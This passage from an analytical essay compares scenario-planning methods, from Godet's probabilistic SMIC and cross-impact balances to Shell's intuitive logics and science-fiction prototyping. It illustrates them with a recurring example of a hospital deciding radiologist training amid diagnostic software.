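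The program looks for probabilities of the four combinations that obey the rules and stay as close as possible to the answers. Suppose the expert also said that the chance of software signing is 80% if there is one supplier and 40% if there are several. The chance that both hypotheses come true is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% when calculated one way and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% when calculated the other way. The adjusted results are:

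| Combination | What the answers imply | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Software may sign, one supplier | 48% and 40% | 44% |
| Software may sign, several suppliers | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 20% |
| Doctor must sign, one supplier | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 12% |
| Doctor must sign, several suppliers | the remainder | 24% |

The chance that software may sign is now 44 + 20 = 64%, and the chance of a single supplier is 44 + 12 = 56%. The expert gave neither figure. In general, the program minimises

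Σ [P(i|j)·P(j) − p(i and j)]² + Σ [P(i|not j)·P(not j) − p(i and not j)]²

over all pairs of hypotheses, where P stands for the expert's answers and p for the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios in which both parts hold. The scenario probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

With two hypotheses there is one best solution, but with more there are usually many, because questions about pairs can settle only the probability of each hypothesis and of each pair. For six hypotheses that makes 6 + 15 = 21 probabilities, while the 64 scenarios have 63 that are free to vary, since all 64 must add up to 1. SEMA acknowledges the problem and chooses the solution that gives the most probable scenario the highest possible probability, arguing that most experts have one future in mind that they consider much likelier than the rest.

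For an expert who has no such future in mind, the rule gives odd results. An expert who gives each of three hypotheses an even chance, and sees no connection between any two of them, would presumably give each of the eight combinations 12.5%. SEMA's rule would instead give 25% to four combinations and nothing to the other four. The four could be those in which none or exactly two of the hypotheses come true, or those in which exactly one or all three do, because either set fits every answer the expert gave.

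The offshore study's six hypotheses included continued American leadership, solidarity within the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and a large increase in reserves outside OPEC's control. SEMA reports that for each expert, only about fifteen of the 64 combinations had a probability above zero. Some of the zeros may come from the tie-breaking rule rather than the experts' opinions, because the algorithm that applied the rule stops at solutions with at most 22 probabilities above zero. SEMA averaged the results over experts chosen to represent different schools of opinion. Its reference scenario was the one in which all six hypotheses came true by 1990.

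### The French steel study

Godet and colleagues' best argument for these calculations is an exercise on the French steel industry. In 1990 and 1991, after several months of work, a group chose six scenarios for 2005 based on three hypotheses, which were weak economic growth of less than 1.8% a year (H1), strong environmental pressures (H2) and strong competition from other materials (H3). The group then used the Prob-Expert program to calculate the probability of each of the eight possible combinations. In the codes below, the three digits stand for H1, H2 and H3 in that order, with 1 for a hypothesis that comes true and 0 for one that does not.

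| Code | Scenario | Chosen by the group? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Black ecological | No | 0.237 |
| 110 | Green steel | No | 0.200 |
| 011 | Green plastic | No | 0.164 |
| 010 | Ecological, and Pink steel | Yes, as two scenarios | 0.147 |
| 101 | Black | Yes | 0.108 |
| 001 | Pink plastic | Yes | 0.071 |
| 000 | Trend | Yes | 0.056 |
| 100 | Sad | Yes | 0.016 |

The probabilities of the five chosen scenarios add up to 0.398 (0.147 + 0.108 + 0.071 + 0.056 + 0.016), or about 40%. Those of the three omitted combinations add up to 0.601, and each of the three was more likely than any scenario the group chose. The two totals add up to 0.999 instead of 1 because of rounding.

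The group's six scenarios also covered only five combinations, because two of them received the same code, 010. The group had defined one by strong environmental pressures and the other by strong growth with conditions that favoured steel. It may have had a real difference in mind, but the calculation used only three yes-or-no hypotheses and could not include it. Counting the 0.147 probability of 010 twice would have put the set's coverage at nearly 55%.

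The group had left out the three combinations because of two seemingly obvious assumptions. It thought a country with weak growth would treat environmental protection as a luxury, which ruled out 110 and 111. It also thought environmental pressure would favour steel over rival materials, which ruled out 011 and, again, 111. In response to the second assumption, Godet and colleagues ask why nobody had imagined recyclable or biodegradable plastics.

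Both assumptions can be checked against the experts' views using the published probabilities. Strong environmental pressures had a probability of 0.437 ÷ 0.561, or about 78%, if growth was weak, and about 71% if it was not. The experts therefore saw no sign of the luxury effect. On the second assumption, they agreed with the group that strong environmental pressures made strong competition from other materials less likely, but they did not consider the combination impossible. Strong competition had a probability of about 54% under strong environmental pressures and about 71% without them.

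The study is good evidence that a sensible group can exclude most of what its own experts expect, but weaker evidence for SMIC itself. The eight figures imply a probability of about 56% for weak growth, 75% for environmental pressure and 58% for competition from other materials. Multiplying these as if the three hypotheses were independent gives the omitted combinations about 61% in total, almost the same as the program's 60%. Three simple estimates could therefore have exposed the gap without SMIC. The study also cannot show that the experts were right about 2005, because Godet and colleagues published these figures in 2000.

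### Consistency without probabilities

Some planners refuse to put probabilities on scenarios, a position that Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, associates with Shell, SRI and Global Business Network. These planners can still use cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published in 2006, to test formally whether a scenario is coherent. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts list the key variables and their possible states, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables. The scores can come from experts or published research.

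For the hospital, suppose again that a licence for unsupervised software favours a single supplier. Suppose also that a single large supplier lobbies successfully for unsupervised software, while several small ones cannot. The scores might be:

| If this is the case | Software may sign | Doctor must sign | Several suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software may sign | | | −2 | +2 |
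| Doctor must sign | | | +1 | −1 |
| Several suppliers | −1 | +1 | | |
| One supplier | +1 | −1 | | |

A scenario is consistent if every state in it scores at least as high as its alternatives, given the other states in the scenario. This is the definition in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which applies the method to scores from simulated experts. "Software may sign, one supplier" and "Doctor must sign, several suppliers" both pass, because the two states in each scenario support each other. The other two combinations fail. If software may sign, for example, one supplier scores +2 and several suppliers score −2, so a scenario that combines software signing with several suppliers is inconsistent.

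With more variables, the analyst adds up the scores from all the other states. If a shortage of radiologists gives +3 to "software may sign" and the presence of several suppliers gives −1, the total is +2, and software signs despite the competition. Analysts can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly change each variable to its highest-scoring state until they reach a consistent scenario or a cycle. Suppose politicians distrust monopolies and, contrary to the table, require a doctor's signature when there is one supplier and relax the rule when there are several. Reversing this one judgement leaves no consistent scenario, where before there were two. The relaxed rule creates a monopoly, politicians tighten the rule, competition returns, politicians relax the rule again, and the cycle repeats.

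Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, explains that ordinary consistency analysis checks only whether two developments can exist together, while cross-impact balances also use the direction of cause and effect. Kosow reports that Schweizer and Kriegler used a reconstruction of this kind to check the storylines behind an earlier set of emissions scenarios from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. The storylines varied widely in their consistency, and the set lacked several fully consistent scenarios. Like the steel study, this case concerns omissions, which readers of a finished report are unlikely to notice.

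Kosow notes that some researchers who study social and technical transitions object to selecting scenarios for consistency, because inconsistencies can be a sign of change under way. In the hospital example, "software may sign, several suppliers" fails the test, yet it could describe the first years after a change in the law, when the hospital would have to choose its contracts. The simulated-expert study adds random shocks to see how well its consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the scores. In a later article, Weimer-Jehle examined 13 reports that had used the method and sorted their users' comments into seven kinds of strength and seven of difficulty. Those users had all chosen the method themselves, so their praise is weak evidence of how it compares with others.

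### Exact results from uncertain answers

The main objection to all these methods is that their results look more exact than the judgements behind them. In the SMIC survey that Godet and colleagues describe, experts mark probabilities on a scale from 1 to 5, yet the steel group received probabilities to three decimal places. SEMA complains that literary scenarios lack credibility because nobody can verify their hypotheses, but its own calculations test only whether an expert's answers agree with one another. A badly informed expert can pass that test, so the calculations do not verify the hypotheses either.

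The results can also depend on a single cell or on how the group divides up its list. In the five-variable matrix, the group might add that accuracy affects use, since hospitals buy software that makes fewer mistakes. The law, use and accuracy then tie at 3 in the squared matrix and at every higher power, so the law no longer comes first. Careful groups could easily differ on this cell, because Arcade and colleagues advise choosing the more direct link when two variables seem to influence each other. If the group instead lists use in public hospitals and use in private hospitals separately, each with the same links as before, the law's score in the squared matrix doubles from 3 to 6, although nothing about the law or the hospitals has changed.

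Defenders accept much of this. Godet and colleagues say that nobody should take MICMAC's results literally, that there is no official way to read them, and that the matrix describes the group's view of the system, not the system itself. They estimate that 80% of the results confirm what people already thought, which gives the group more reason to look at the remaining 20%. SEMA found that managers who filled in a matrix together discovered they had been confusing causes with effects or explaining the same event in contradictory ways. For this reason, Godet and colleagues oppose dividing the matrix among individuals, even though that would save time.

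This is a good defence of filling in the matrix, but a weaker one of the calculations that follow. A surprising rank could be a discovery or the result of one doubtful cell, and the group cannot tell which until it changes the doubtful cells and reruns the program. The defence is weaker still for SMIC, because a group that uses the probabilities to choose which scenarios to develop is already taking them fairly literally. If most of the benefit comes from making group members explain their assumptions to one another, a well-run discussion might provide it without a matrix.

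## The Shell tradition: rigour as a disciplined conversation

Planners in the Shell tradition rely on a discussion of this kind. In their method, intuitive logics, a group works through a series of workshops, usually without assigning probabilities. Participants judge for themselves what causes what, but each scenario must follow a chain of causes that the others can accept. Metz and Sadler-Smith (2026), in *Bringing Back Intuition into Scenario Planning*, value participants' gut feeling and tacit knowledge because these can challenge conventional thinking.

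### Changing how managers see their business

According to Harvard Business Review, Shell brought Wack in to win the attention of its most senior executives. He won it in 1972, but most of the company carried on as before. Wack concluded that he had been trying to write a good document when he should have been trying to change the picture of the business in managers' heads. He called this picture their "microcosm" and thought whole companies had one too. During a sabbatical in Japan, he noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the same market differently and so behaved differently, each rationally.

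Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite research that supports him. Scottish textile producers saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors, although foreign companies were the greater threat. Managers at a British clothing retailer played down signs that their strategy was failing. A more exact calculation would not have helped the Scottish firms if it had left out foreign companies.

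The Shell tradition puts the conversation with managers first, so a scenario has to bear on a decision that worries them and contradict something they take for granted. Shell's 1973 scenarios did both. Shell's planners used them to warn exploration and production managers that the company was about to lose most of its oil concessions, and to warn refiners and marketers that theirs would become a low-growth industry. Oil demand had always grown faster than the economy, so a company that built a refinery too early only had to wait a year or two for demand to catch up. Without that growth, the same mistake would be much more expensive.

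A scenario could pass both tests and still be wrong, so Wack also required a sound analysis of reality, such as his team's study of the oil-producing countries. His explanation of later failures is less convincing. He writes that when managers ignored a scenario, the reason was always that it had not addressed their deepest concerns. A planner can say this of any ignored scenario, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

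Two former Shell planners turned these ideas into a method others could use. Kees van der Heijden described scenario work as a "strategic conversation" and tested scenarios against a company's "business idea", its formula for success. Schwartz popularised the use of outsiders to unsettle the group. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think Shell's later scenarios had more impact because senior leaders owned them, even if they were perhaps less brilliant. But the conversation was only part of the change, because Shell also had to train its staff and redesign its planning system.

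### From interviews to storylines

In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard method into eight stages, from agreeing on the issue and time horizon to writing four storylines. The hospital group's decision about training radiologists shows how these stages work.

A facilitator usually starts by interviewing the people who will make the decision, to find out what worries them. The group then lists driving forces, writing each on a separate note. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, in *Teaching scenario planning*, let each participant offer one idea in turn and forbid criticism at this stage, because a superior's reaction can silence people. The group then sorts the notes into clusters and draws arrows to show which force affects which. Six of their MBA students, studying the future of health and education in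 sub-Saharan Africa, listed 81 factors and spent about an hour moving the notes around a wall to group them into eight clusters.

Facilitators also invite "remarkable people", outsiders whose knowledge can challenge the group's assumptions. A group studying cheap air travel might invite an expert on high-speed rail, and the hospital group might invite an insurer who prices the risk of medical errors.

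The group then ranks the clusters by their impact on the decision and by how uncertain their outcome is. The hospital's ranking might look like this:

| Cluster | Possible outcomes | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability law | Software may sign reports, or a doctor must | High | High |
| Market for software | Several suppliers, or one | High | High |
| Demand for scans | Fast growth, or slow | High | Low |
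| Supply of new radiologists | Plentiful, or short | High | Low |
| Reliability of the software | Steady, or a serious failure | High | Low |
| Patients' trust | Patients accept software reports, or refuse them | Medium | High |
| New tests that replace scans | Few, or many | Medium | Medium |

The two clusters with the most impact and uncertainty become the axes of the matrix. Here the axes are the law and the market, which give the four futures described earlier.

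Before going further, the group checks that all four pairings are possible. If it rejects one or two, the axes are not independent and it has to choose another axis. The hospital's axes might fail a strict check, because two of the four pairings were inconsistent under the cross-impact scores in the previous section. The method has no rule for how strict to be, so a lenient facilitator could still keep these axes.

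Four subgroups then write one storyline each. The stories describe only the conditions the hospital would face, not its actions. Finally, managers assess their current strategy and its alternatives against each scenario, often with ticks and crosses, and choose which early signs to watch for.

### What the matrix leaves out

Seven clusters with two outcomes each give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Each cell of the matrix fixes the outcomes of two clusters and leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations for the other five, of which the group writes up one. The other five clusters get whatever outcomes suit the story, although users of the method say nothing is lost because they work these clusters into the storylines. In the hospital's case, the software could work well in all four futures, because the group thought its reliability was predictable. Wright and Goodwin warn that a different choice of axes could have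 produced quite different scenarios.

The axes can also turn into a choice between good and bad. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin's own example suggests this, although they say that their process avoids purely optimistic and pessimistic futures. The students' first axis was governance within the region, which ran from peaceful and effective to corrupt and unstable. Their second was the influence of the outside world, which ran from debt relief and fair trade to protectionism and unrest. One of the four cells therefore had to be good on both axes, and another had to be bad on both.

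The list of driving forces may be conventional from the start. Frances O'Brien taught the method at Warwick Business School for 15 years to more than 1,000 participants and found that they kept choosing exchange rates, interest rates and whatever was in the news, such as terrorism. This is a problem for a method meant to challenge assumptions, although students may have less at stake than managers.

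Extreme outcomes are also easy to miss. Wright and Goodwin point out that if economic growth ranges from –1% to 4% across a set of scenarios, actual growth could still fall outside that range. At the other extreme, employees of a British defence company sometimes proposed scenarios with meteor strikes or alien invasions. Intuitive logics excludes such events because no chain of causes leads to them from the present, but this also excludes some real dangers, such as natural disasters.

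The early signs are less reliable than they look. In the earlier hospital storyline, a staff shortage led ministers to license unsupervised software. A hospital that watched only for a shortage would get no warning if a court ruling had the same result. Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, think the standard method concentrates too much on "efficient causes", the events that set off later events. Following Aristotle, they want planners to consider other kinds of cause too, such as the laws that permit an action and the motives of those with the power to take it.

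### The refusal of probabilities

Wright and Goodwin argue that a probability for a unique event could be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell. After a few hundred forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days, but nobody can run this check on the chance that software will sign radiology reports in 2036. Wright and Goodwin cite Philip Tetlock's study of about 28,000 political and economic predictions by some 280 experts, who usually did no better than simple statistical models.

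They add that any detailed scenario has a tiny chance of coming true exactly as written. This is a good reason not to put a probability on a storyline, but it does not apply to the four cells of the matrix. If each of the two questions has only two possible answers, one of the cells must turn out to be right, and the experts in the previous section could estimate the probability of each.

Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds a deeper justification in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Probabilities must add up to 100%, which requires a complete list of possible futures. If the hospital group has divided 100% among four futures and someone thinks of a fifth, the group must take some probability from the first four, even though it has learned nothing new about them. Shackle proposed that people instead judge how hard each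 outcome is to believe. The group can then find the fifth future quite believable without finding the other four any less believable.

The objection to this is that money is limited. Suppose the hospital can afford either to train extra doctors, in case the law keeps requiring their signature, or to build its own software, in case one supplier takes the whole market, but not both. Each safeguard would be useful in two of the four futures, so unweighted scenarios give no reason to prefer either. The managers who choose one have still weighted the futures, but nobody else can see or question their weights.

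Users of intuitive logics usually reply that the hospital should look for a robust strategy, but robustness also costs money. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares adaptive strategies with the safety rules for twin-engine aircraft, which fly a longer route to stay within reach of somewhere to land in an emergency. Whether the longer route is worth the fuel depends on how often engines fail. Wright and Goodwin admit that no organisation can prepare for every scenario and that researchers have not worked out when preparation is worth its cost. They recommend options that an organisation can insure or scale up or down, and options that diversify its business. This is sensible advice, but the hospital cannot use it to work out how much to pay for flexibility.

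In practice, the Shell tradition sometimes judges likelihood. Wack called one family of the 1972 scenarios the most likely. In 1973 he added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late. He did not believe in either, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Wright and Goodwin suggest that planners list surprise events separately and filter them by perceived likelihood and impact. The disagreement with Godet is therefore partly about whether to write the probabilities down.

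### An art without a theory

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) reviews the academic criticism of scenario planning. Strategy writers such as Henry Mintzberg and Michael Porter regarded it as an art practised by consultants. Mintzberg thought planners were speculating about several futures in the hope of hitting on the right one. Published versions of intuitive logics range from five steps to fifteen or more, and without a theory of why the method works, nobody can say which steps are necessary.

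The reviewers also find that the basic method does nothing to stop junior staff from deferring to their managers, and that it may strengthen the views the group already holds. They add that it takes little account of people who have power over the outcome or of those it would harm. The hospital's matrix, for example, leaves out a patient in a small town whose local scanning unit closes.

Several fixes aim to make the conversation more demanding. For example, subgroups can criticise each other's storylines once they have written them. In a 1989 experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used this kind of organised conflict rated their own decisions more highly than groups that sought consensus did. However, people may think better of a decision because they have argued hard for it.

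### Reasoning backwards and adding the missing people

Wright and Goodwin's main fix is to start from the outcome. The group names an objective, imagines the best and worst results it could plausibly get, and works out what would cause them. It then keeps asking whether an even more extreme result is possible until it can write down reasons why not. In their example, a London taxi firm gains customers when underground trains are slow. A 30-minute train journey could not plausibly drop below 20 minutes soon, but it could take much longer if the authorities started searching bags after a terrorist attack.

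Suppose the hospital's objective is to report every scan within a day, and the worst result is a delay of two weeks. A faulty update could disable the software when the hospital has too few doctors to read the scans instead. If every hospital in the country used the same product, the delay would be longer still, because there would be no spare doctors to hire. The group has now found the failure its matrix left out and knows what to watch for, such as the share of hospitals that depend on one product. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, by Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, connects scenarios with the search for such "weak signals" more generally.

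People are poor at listing causes, so this method will miss some. Wording the question as if the event had already happened may help. A 1989 study by Mitchell and colleagues found that people thought of more causes when they imagined this.

Stakeholder analysis helps the group account for people missing from the scenario. The group lists everyone who could affect the outcome or suffer from it, and charts them by power and interest. The students working on sub-Saharan Africa had first assumed that children would have a major influence on the outcome, but saw from the chart that children had almost no power. In a more thorough version, outsiders play the stakeholders and respond to each turn of the story, and the group revises the storyline to fit their responses.

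Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, describe a "critical scenario method", in which the group asks who gains and who loses in each scenario, and through what power. They admit that there is no empirical evidence that the method works. It can also leave the people affected as subjects of research rather than participants. Including them may not be enough. Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 participatory projects that found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two.

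### Scoring strategies against scenarios

The last repair replaces the ticks and crosses with multi-criteria scoring. If the hospital has three strategies, two objectives and four scenarios, it has to make 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 judgements. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin note that people who face so many at once tend to look only at the most important objective. With multi-criteria scoring, people make the judgements one at a time and combine them with explicit weights.

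Suppose the objectives are low cost and prompt results. For each objective, the group gives 100 to the best outcome anywhere in the table below, 0 to the worst, and scores in between to the rest. Each strategy's overall score is the average of its cost and promptness scores, shown in that order in brackets, so the two objectives have equal weight. A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its overall score and the best overall score in that future.

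| Strategy | Software may sign, several suppliers | Software may sign, one supplier | Doctor must sign, several suppliers | Doctor must sign, one supplier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve training | 95 (100, 90) | 70 (70, 70) | 25 (40, 10) | 10 (20, 0) | 55 |
| Keep training steady | 80 (70, 90) | 65 (50, 80) | 70 (60, 80) | 55 (40, 70) | 15 |
| Expand training | 55 (20, 90) | 45 (0, 90) | 50 (30, 70) | 65 (30, 100) | 40 |

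Steady training is best in only one future, but its largest regret is by far the smallest. This result does not depend much on the weights, since halving training does better on this measure only if cost carries more than seven-eighths of the weight.

The result depends on what the group means by robust. Some authors define a robust strategy as one whose scores vary little between scenarios. By that definition, expanding training would win, because its scores span 20 points and those of steady training span 25, although it does worse in three of the four futures. The weights may also need to change between scenarios, since a hospital with long queues is likely to care more about promptness. When Montibeller and colleagues tried the scoring method in 2006, using the same weights in every scenario caused problems.

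The scores also partly answer the objection about limited money. Suppose that one supplier and several suppliers are equally likely, whatever the law. Compared with steady training, halving training then scores an average of 10 points more if software may sign and 45 points less if a doctor must sign. Halving training is therefore the better bet only if the chance that software may sign is above 45 ÷ 55, or about 82%. The group only has to agree on whether the chance is above that threshold, not on an exact figure. The expert's adjusted figure in the previous section, 64%, is below it.

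### How far the repairs close the gap

Scoring makes intuitive logics almost as transparent as the formal methods, because a critic can challenge any of the 24 judgements or the weights. It still falls well short of them in coherence. Seven clusters form 21 pairs, and the workshop formally checks only the pair that forms the axes, while an analyst who uses cross-impact balances scores all 21. The group also does not learn how many combinations it has left out. The French steel group's mistaken assumptions could easily have gone unchallenged in a workshop, since they had seemed obvious to everyone.

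The repaired method may even handle extreme outcomes better than morphological analysis, which can combine only the components that someone has listed. A group that reasons backwards from a disaster has a reason to look for new components. *Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA* tries to combine these strengths by scoring strategies against a larger and more diverse set of scenarios.

Wright, Cairns and colleagues go further and call the repaired method a well-founded alternative to decision analysis, the standard way of choosing with probabilities. They argue that Shackle's theory now gives it a formal basis, but this holds only for people who accept his axioms. They judged the method against a list of six desirable features rather than by the decisions it led to, and they had devised several of the repairs themselves. Ram and Montibeller (2013), in *Exploring the impact of evaluating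 strategic options in a scenario-based multi-criteria framework*, found very limited evidence of how scoring performs in practice.

The repairs also make the method slower, and senior managers already tend to miss the workshops. Anonymous questionnaires can collect their views, but without the conversation that was supposed to change their minds. Managers who do attend may still not act. In one project that the 2019 review describes, senior members of several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them, but months later there was little or no sign that they had followed up. One explanation was that other people decided policy at the highest level.

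## The case for stories and how science-fiction prototyping is done

Managers may also ignore a scenario because it is dull. Michael Burnam-Fink, who studied the governance of new technologies at Arizona State University, made this argument in several pieces between 2012 and 2015. Planners broadly agree that scenarios are stories, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) includes story form in its definition. Yet in *Creating narrative scenarios* (2015), Burnam-Fink points out that scenarios in business and government often have no protagonist, no plot that moves towards a resolution and little imagery. In such cases, the storytelling starts only when someone summarises the results at the end of a workshop. Burnam-Fink prefers narrative scenarios, which have characters, a conflict and a resolution.

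### What characters and conflict add

Governments have the most influence over a technology early in its development, when nobody can yet measure its risks or benefits. Scenario planning is a standard way to deal with this uncertainty. However, in the talk *Narrative Foresight Techniques for Scenario Generation using “Eventuality”*, Burnam-Fink (2014) reports that policy-makers and the public often do not trust the scenarios that workshops produce. The slides include a typical example, a two-by-two matrix of governance and the economy in Africa in 2025, with names such as "Atlas Stands Tall" and "Petrified Forest" for its four futures. Burnam-Fink then remarks that scenarios are stories, but "bad stories".

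A matrix describes the conditions of a future but leaves out the people who would live in it. In the hospital's table, the entry for halving training under a single supplier was "Savings until the contract ends, then no bargaining power". In a story, a finance director with a deficit to close would want to sign that contract, and the head of radiology would refuse to give up the training posts. Both would be doing their jobs, and the writer would have to work out which of them the hospital's rules favour. Burnam-Fink argues that this kind of conflict reveals people's values, their rival versions of the future and possible ways to agree. Readers can follow it without technical or policy expertise.

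He also wants people to tell stories while they make scenarios, because much of the benefit of scenario planning comes from taking part. Subgroups in the Shell tradition do write storylines, but they leave out the organisation's own choices, so no participant has to make decisions in a role such as finance director. *Futures Literacy through Narrative* describes a project, FLiNT, that goes beyond writing and uses oral storytelling, improvisation and collaborative theatre to create futures.

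As evidence that fiction works, Burnam-Fink says that foresight based on science fiction has a long record of mobilising action on genetically modified organisms, space colonisation and personal computing. This record shows that stories can recruit people, but not that they help people decide well. Space colonisation had enthusiasts as committed as those of personal computing, but there are still no space colonies. The record also leaves out the stories that nobody acted on.

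He cites the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that ethicists discuss remote speculations about nanotechnology as if they were current problems, and he hopes that a concrete plot will limit such speculation. A plot could easily encourage it instead, because a remote danger feels closer once it has happened to a character.

### Why a well-told future is easier to believe and act on

Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, explain why it might matter how well a story is told. They argue that people find a story plausible partly because it feels right, and that this feeling depends on the tastes and identity they share with their group. Storytelling is a "technology" in that people can use it, well or badly, to make a future believable.

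One of their two cases comes from Herodotus. When the Persians invaded Greece, the oracle at Delphi first told the Athenians to flee. A second, more ambiguous answer told them to trust in their "wooden walls" and predicted deaths at Salamis. The professional interpreters thought the walls were the fleet and that it would lose. The general Themistocles agreed about the fleet but said the Persians would lose. Most Athenians preferred his reading, which allowed them to fight, and they won.

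The other case is Miami Beach, most of which scientists expected to be under water once the sea had risen four feet. Leading politicians rejected their account and promised continued growth. Land prices kept rising and developers kept building.

These examples are awkward for anyone who wants better stories in planning, because in both, people chose the future that suited their self-image. In Miami they did so against good evidence. However, the Miami case rests on one newspaper article, and a developer who expects to sell within two years can build there without believing either story. The case is still reason to suspect that people may believe an attractive scenario too readily and discount an ugly one too much.

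Eidinow and Ramirez recommend that people build stories together. One person proposes a version, a second objects, and the first revises it until both find it plausible. They then take it to a third person. Eidinow and Ramirez compare this process to debugging software before its release. The process works only if the second person has different tastes from the first, which is one reason to invite outsiders.

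Conviction narrative theory gives stories a larger role, holding that people normally use them to decide when they cannot calculate. In standard decision theory, a burglar who sees a 20% chance of arrest, valued at −8, and an 80% chance of getting away, valued at +3, breaks in because the expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, object that in many everyday decisions people cannot list the outcomes, let alone put numbers on them. They think people instead adopt a story that explains the situation, use it to imagine where each choice would lead, and notice how they feel about the result. A government that sees a new virus as a kind of flu will imagine a different future from one that sees it as a plague, and will choose differently.

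*Selecting futures* (Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett, 2021) summarises some of the evidence, which comes from interviews with money managers. Ninety per cent of the managers told at least one story about why an investment offered exceptional gains, and 88% told at least one that calmed their doubts, for instance about the competence of a company's management. They may have made up some of these stories afterwards to justify a choice. But if the theory is even roughly right, a planner who gives managers only a matrix leaves them to supply the story themselves.

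The theory also gives a reason to distrust a single gripping story. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett distinguish an "integrated" state, in which people act while still noticing their doubts, from a "divided" state, in which they notice only what supports the story. During the dot-com boom, the long prospectuses in which companies warned investors of possible difficulties got little attention, and a company could raise its valuation by adding ".com" to its name or, after the crash, by removing it. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett suggest asking of any plan, "where is the ambivalence?" By that test, a story about a new technology that leaves readers with only hope or only dread is a poor basis for a decision.

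### Brian David Johnson's five steps

The best-known method for writing such stories came from the chip maker Intel, which hired the engineer Brian David Johnson in the 2000s to work on internet-connected televisions, when few people could imagine what these would be for. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sci-fi prototyping*, his team put short stories about the future of television into Intel's chip specifications, and Johnson gave the stories to film studios and companies such as Sony and Orange.

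Johnson later became Intel's chief futurist and wrote a book on the method. Kymäläinen's *Creative Prototyping as an Inter-Dimensional Portal Between Disciplines* quotes Johnson's definition of science-fiction prototypes as stories "grounded in current science and engineering research" that people can use to explore many futures. Johnson thinks they are most useful when engineers use what they learn from a story in their research, as they would with a trial version of a machine.

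The method has five steps:

1. Choose a technology and build a world around it, with a person in a particular place.
2. Introduce the scientific inflection point, at which the technology or a new threat changes that world.
3. Work out what the change does to people.
4. Bring the characters to a human inflection point, at which they find a solution or discover that there is none.
5. Ask what the story has taught you.

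For the hospital group, the technology could be software that reports scans without a doctor. The story is set in 2038, in one of the group's small-town hospitals. Its law and market come from one cell of the matrix, in which software may sign reports and only one supplier is left. The group has kept its training steady, so it still employs radiologists. Marta, a radiographer, takes the scans. Dr Osei, the only radiologist on site, reads the few that the software marks as uncertain.

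The scientific inflection point is an update after which the software marks almost nothing as uncertain. At first everyone is pleased. Results arrive within minutes, the waiting list disappears, and Osei, with no scans to read, spends his days on committees. Two years later, Marta sees a faint shadow on a patient's lung in a scan that the software reports as normal. Staff may overrule the software, but if they do and are wrong, the supplier pays nothing under the contract.

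The human inflection point comes when Marta takes the scan to Osei and he realises that he is no longer sure what he is looking at. He overrules the software anyway. The patient has a biopsy, which finds nothing and leaves him with a collapsed lung. Osei never overrules the software again, even when it misses a cancer the following year that Marta has pointed out to him.

In the fifth step, the group returns to its decision. It had favoured steady training partly because, with a single supplier, it "can fall back on its own staff". The story gives it a reason to doubt that entry. Doctors who stop reading scans may lose the skill, and a badly drafted contract may stop them from using whatever skill they have left. The group could make its radiologists read some routine scans before they see the software's answer, and it could bargain over who pays when a doctor overrules the software. Neither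 idea concerns the group's original question of how many radiologists to train. The story is not evidence that the skill would fade within two years, so the group would have to look that up.

Johnson's recent prototypes are darker. Farsight's *How futurists use science fiction to model future threats* describes *Two Days After Tuesday*, a graphic novella for the network company Cisco. In it, hackers send a fraudulent message to someone at the edge of a supply chain, use it to open a gap in a port's security, and set off a radioactive bomb in Manhattan. Johnson wants readers to ask what could have stopped the hackers at each step. He calls scenario planning "bloodless" and considers it still necessary but no longer sufficient.

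### The story against Godet's five conditions

Godet and his colleagues thought that fiction rarely meets their conditions and that a moving text can seduce its readers. The hospital story meets the conditions better than they would expect. It is relevant because the writer started from the group's own decision, which Orwell had no reason to do. It is important because the group would change its contracts if it took the story seriously.

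Stories have a mixed record on coherence. To write out a particular day, an author has to decide who is in the building and what they know how to do, which is how the idle radiologist was discovered. But readers overlook gaps in a plot that an analyst would question. A reader absorbed in Osei's choice is unlikely to ask whether the competition authority would have allowed a single supplier in the first place, whereas someone filling in a cross-impact table would have to consider it.

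The story meets the condition of likelihood if likelihood means plausibility, since each step could happen. But Johnson tells writers that the darker the problem, the better the story, and a group that follows this advice will produce important futures more readily than likely ones.

Transparency is the hardest condition for fiction to meet. A readable story may win people over, as Godet wanted, but it lacks the documented assumptions that McBain asks for. A reader can't tell from the story that a collapsed lung is a known complication of a biopsy and that the contract clause is invented.

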